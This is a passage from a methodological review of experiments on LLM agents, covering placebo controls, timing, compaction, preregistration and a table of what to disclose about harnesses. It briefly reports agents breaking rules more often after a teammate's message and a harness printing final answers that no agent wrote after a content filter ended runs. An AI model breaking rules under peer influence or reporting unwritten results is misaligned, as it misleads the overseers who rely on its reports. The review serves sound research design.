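They were also right to keep their pilot separate, because its result was the reverse of the main study's. In the pilot's five versions of the task, four agents reached the main checkpoint with the placebo and two with no message. In the main study, 65 percent reached it with the placebo and 73 percent with no message. A pilot that small is useful for finding faults but not for predicting the direction of an effect.

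The study is less useful as a guide to timing. The message always came after the second completed command, and a run could last at most 120 turns. The paper doesn't specify whether the stored order was random. A fixed order prevents researchers from rearranging runs after seeing results, but it balances the conditions over time only if the researchers also randomise or alternate them.

In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) combined placebos with copies. He froze a team of agents just before its last member acted, then gave that agent its teammate's real message, a neutral placebo in the same format, or nothing. On tasks that the agent could do safely without help, it broke the rules in 21.4 percent of cases with the real message, 5.0 percent with the placebo, and 1.0 percent with nothing. Without the placebo, Zhu would have attributed about 20 percentage points to the message's content instead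 of 16. Each agent took only one action, so the study cannot show how long the effect lasts.

A control group can also do the same amount of work as the treatment group. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, agents in a solo control group made as many model calls as agents that talked to each other, 960 per run, so extra calls can't explain a difference between the groups.

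Other studies have one safeguard but lack another. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), four outside judges rated 1,200 separate conversations after every four turns, so the measurements never entered the agents' context. But the ratings, and the reminders in some conditions, came at fixed intervals, so a four-turn cycle could go unnoticed. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* compared agents that kept their memory with agents that reset, on the same tasks in the same order. Because of the cost, the study repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6-Sol but ran it only once for each of the other agents.

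### Three designs still to be tried

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes three experiments, not yet carried out, on how errors arise and spread. One varies both the number of steps between an agent learning a fact and needing it, and the way the history is summarised. In the seven-day example, some agents could face their first deletion on day one and others on day five, with compaction either frequent or rare.

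Another adds operations with known correct results, to test whether making the job longer causes failures by itself. The third inserts a fault, such as a false premise or an outdated reply, at a chosen stage of the work and tracks where it spreads.

All three would include runs without the change, randomise by task or trial, fix the budget and treat results from the same task as related. These safeguards are sound, but the proposal doesn't randomise when a fault arrives. An experimenter would have to add that so that faults don't always arrive at the same point in a compaction cycle.

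Wang and colleagues also found a reason to record what produced each result. They examined 58 failed runs by a hand-built team of agents, taken from a public collection. A model provider's content filter had ended 26 of them, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

### What to register and disclose

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on choices that researchers seldom report. Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number pulls a model's estimates towards it, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. In some combinations the pull was stronger than it usually is in people, in some there was none, and in some the estimates moved away from the number.

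Under Vaccaro's template, researchers must register the exact model version, full prompts, retry limits and rules for excluding results before collecting data. They must also say how many prompts and models they tried in the pilot. Vaccaro argues that cheap repetition makes selective reporting easier, in reply to researchers who consider registration pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and can be repeated at will. In a seven-day study, the experimenter should also register the number of 12-hour copies, because these are cheap enough to repeat casually even though the full run is not.

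A registered plan can still change if the researchers report the changes. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) planned to have 200 failed episodes checked but found only 106 in its archive, so it had all 106 checked and reported the deviation. Researchers also need to report when the results of one study shape the next. *Late but Valuable* (2026) fixed one study's analysis script before that study's first model call and tested the script only on synthetic data. It also acknowledges that earlier results shaped its later studies, and that the error control within each study doesn't account for this.

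*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes a standard "Harness Card" for describing the agent's software, including its tools, context compression, persistent memory, retry rules, logs and permissions. Readers also need a record of what happened during each run so they can judge carryover and timing.

| What to disclose | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| The planned and actual order of conditions in every run, with switch times | Whether a change over time could pass for an effect of the condition |
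| What the experimenter reset, kept and dropped from the analysis at each switch | Which channels could have carried an earlier condition forward |
| The text, due time and delivery time of every probe, including skipped ones | Whether probes missed the agent's busy periods |
| The time of every compaction, with the summary it produced | Whether probes fell into step with compaction, and whether they survived in the summaries |
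| Dated versions of the memory files | Whether the agent wrote down a probe or an old instruction |
| The times of nightly jobs, wake-ups and other regular events | Whether a slow trend could be a false one |
| What each saved point included, and how unprobed copies compared with the original | Whether the copies were a fair substitute for the original |
| The dates of each run and the model version returned with each reply | Whether the model changed during the study |
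| The number of runs started, finished, failed and repeated under each condition | Whether missing runs could favour one condition |
| All pilot runs, and every change to the plan after them | Whether earlier results influenced the final design |
| The assumed carryover gap, and the gap that would change the conclusion | How much the result depends on that assumption |
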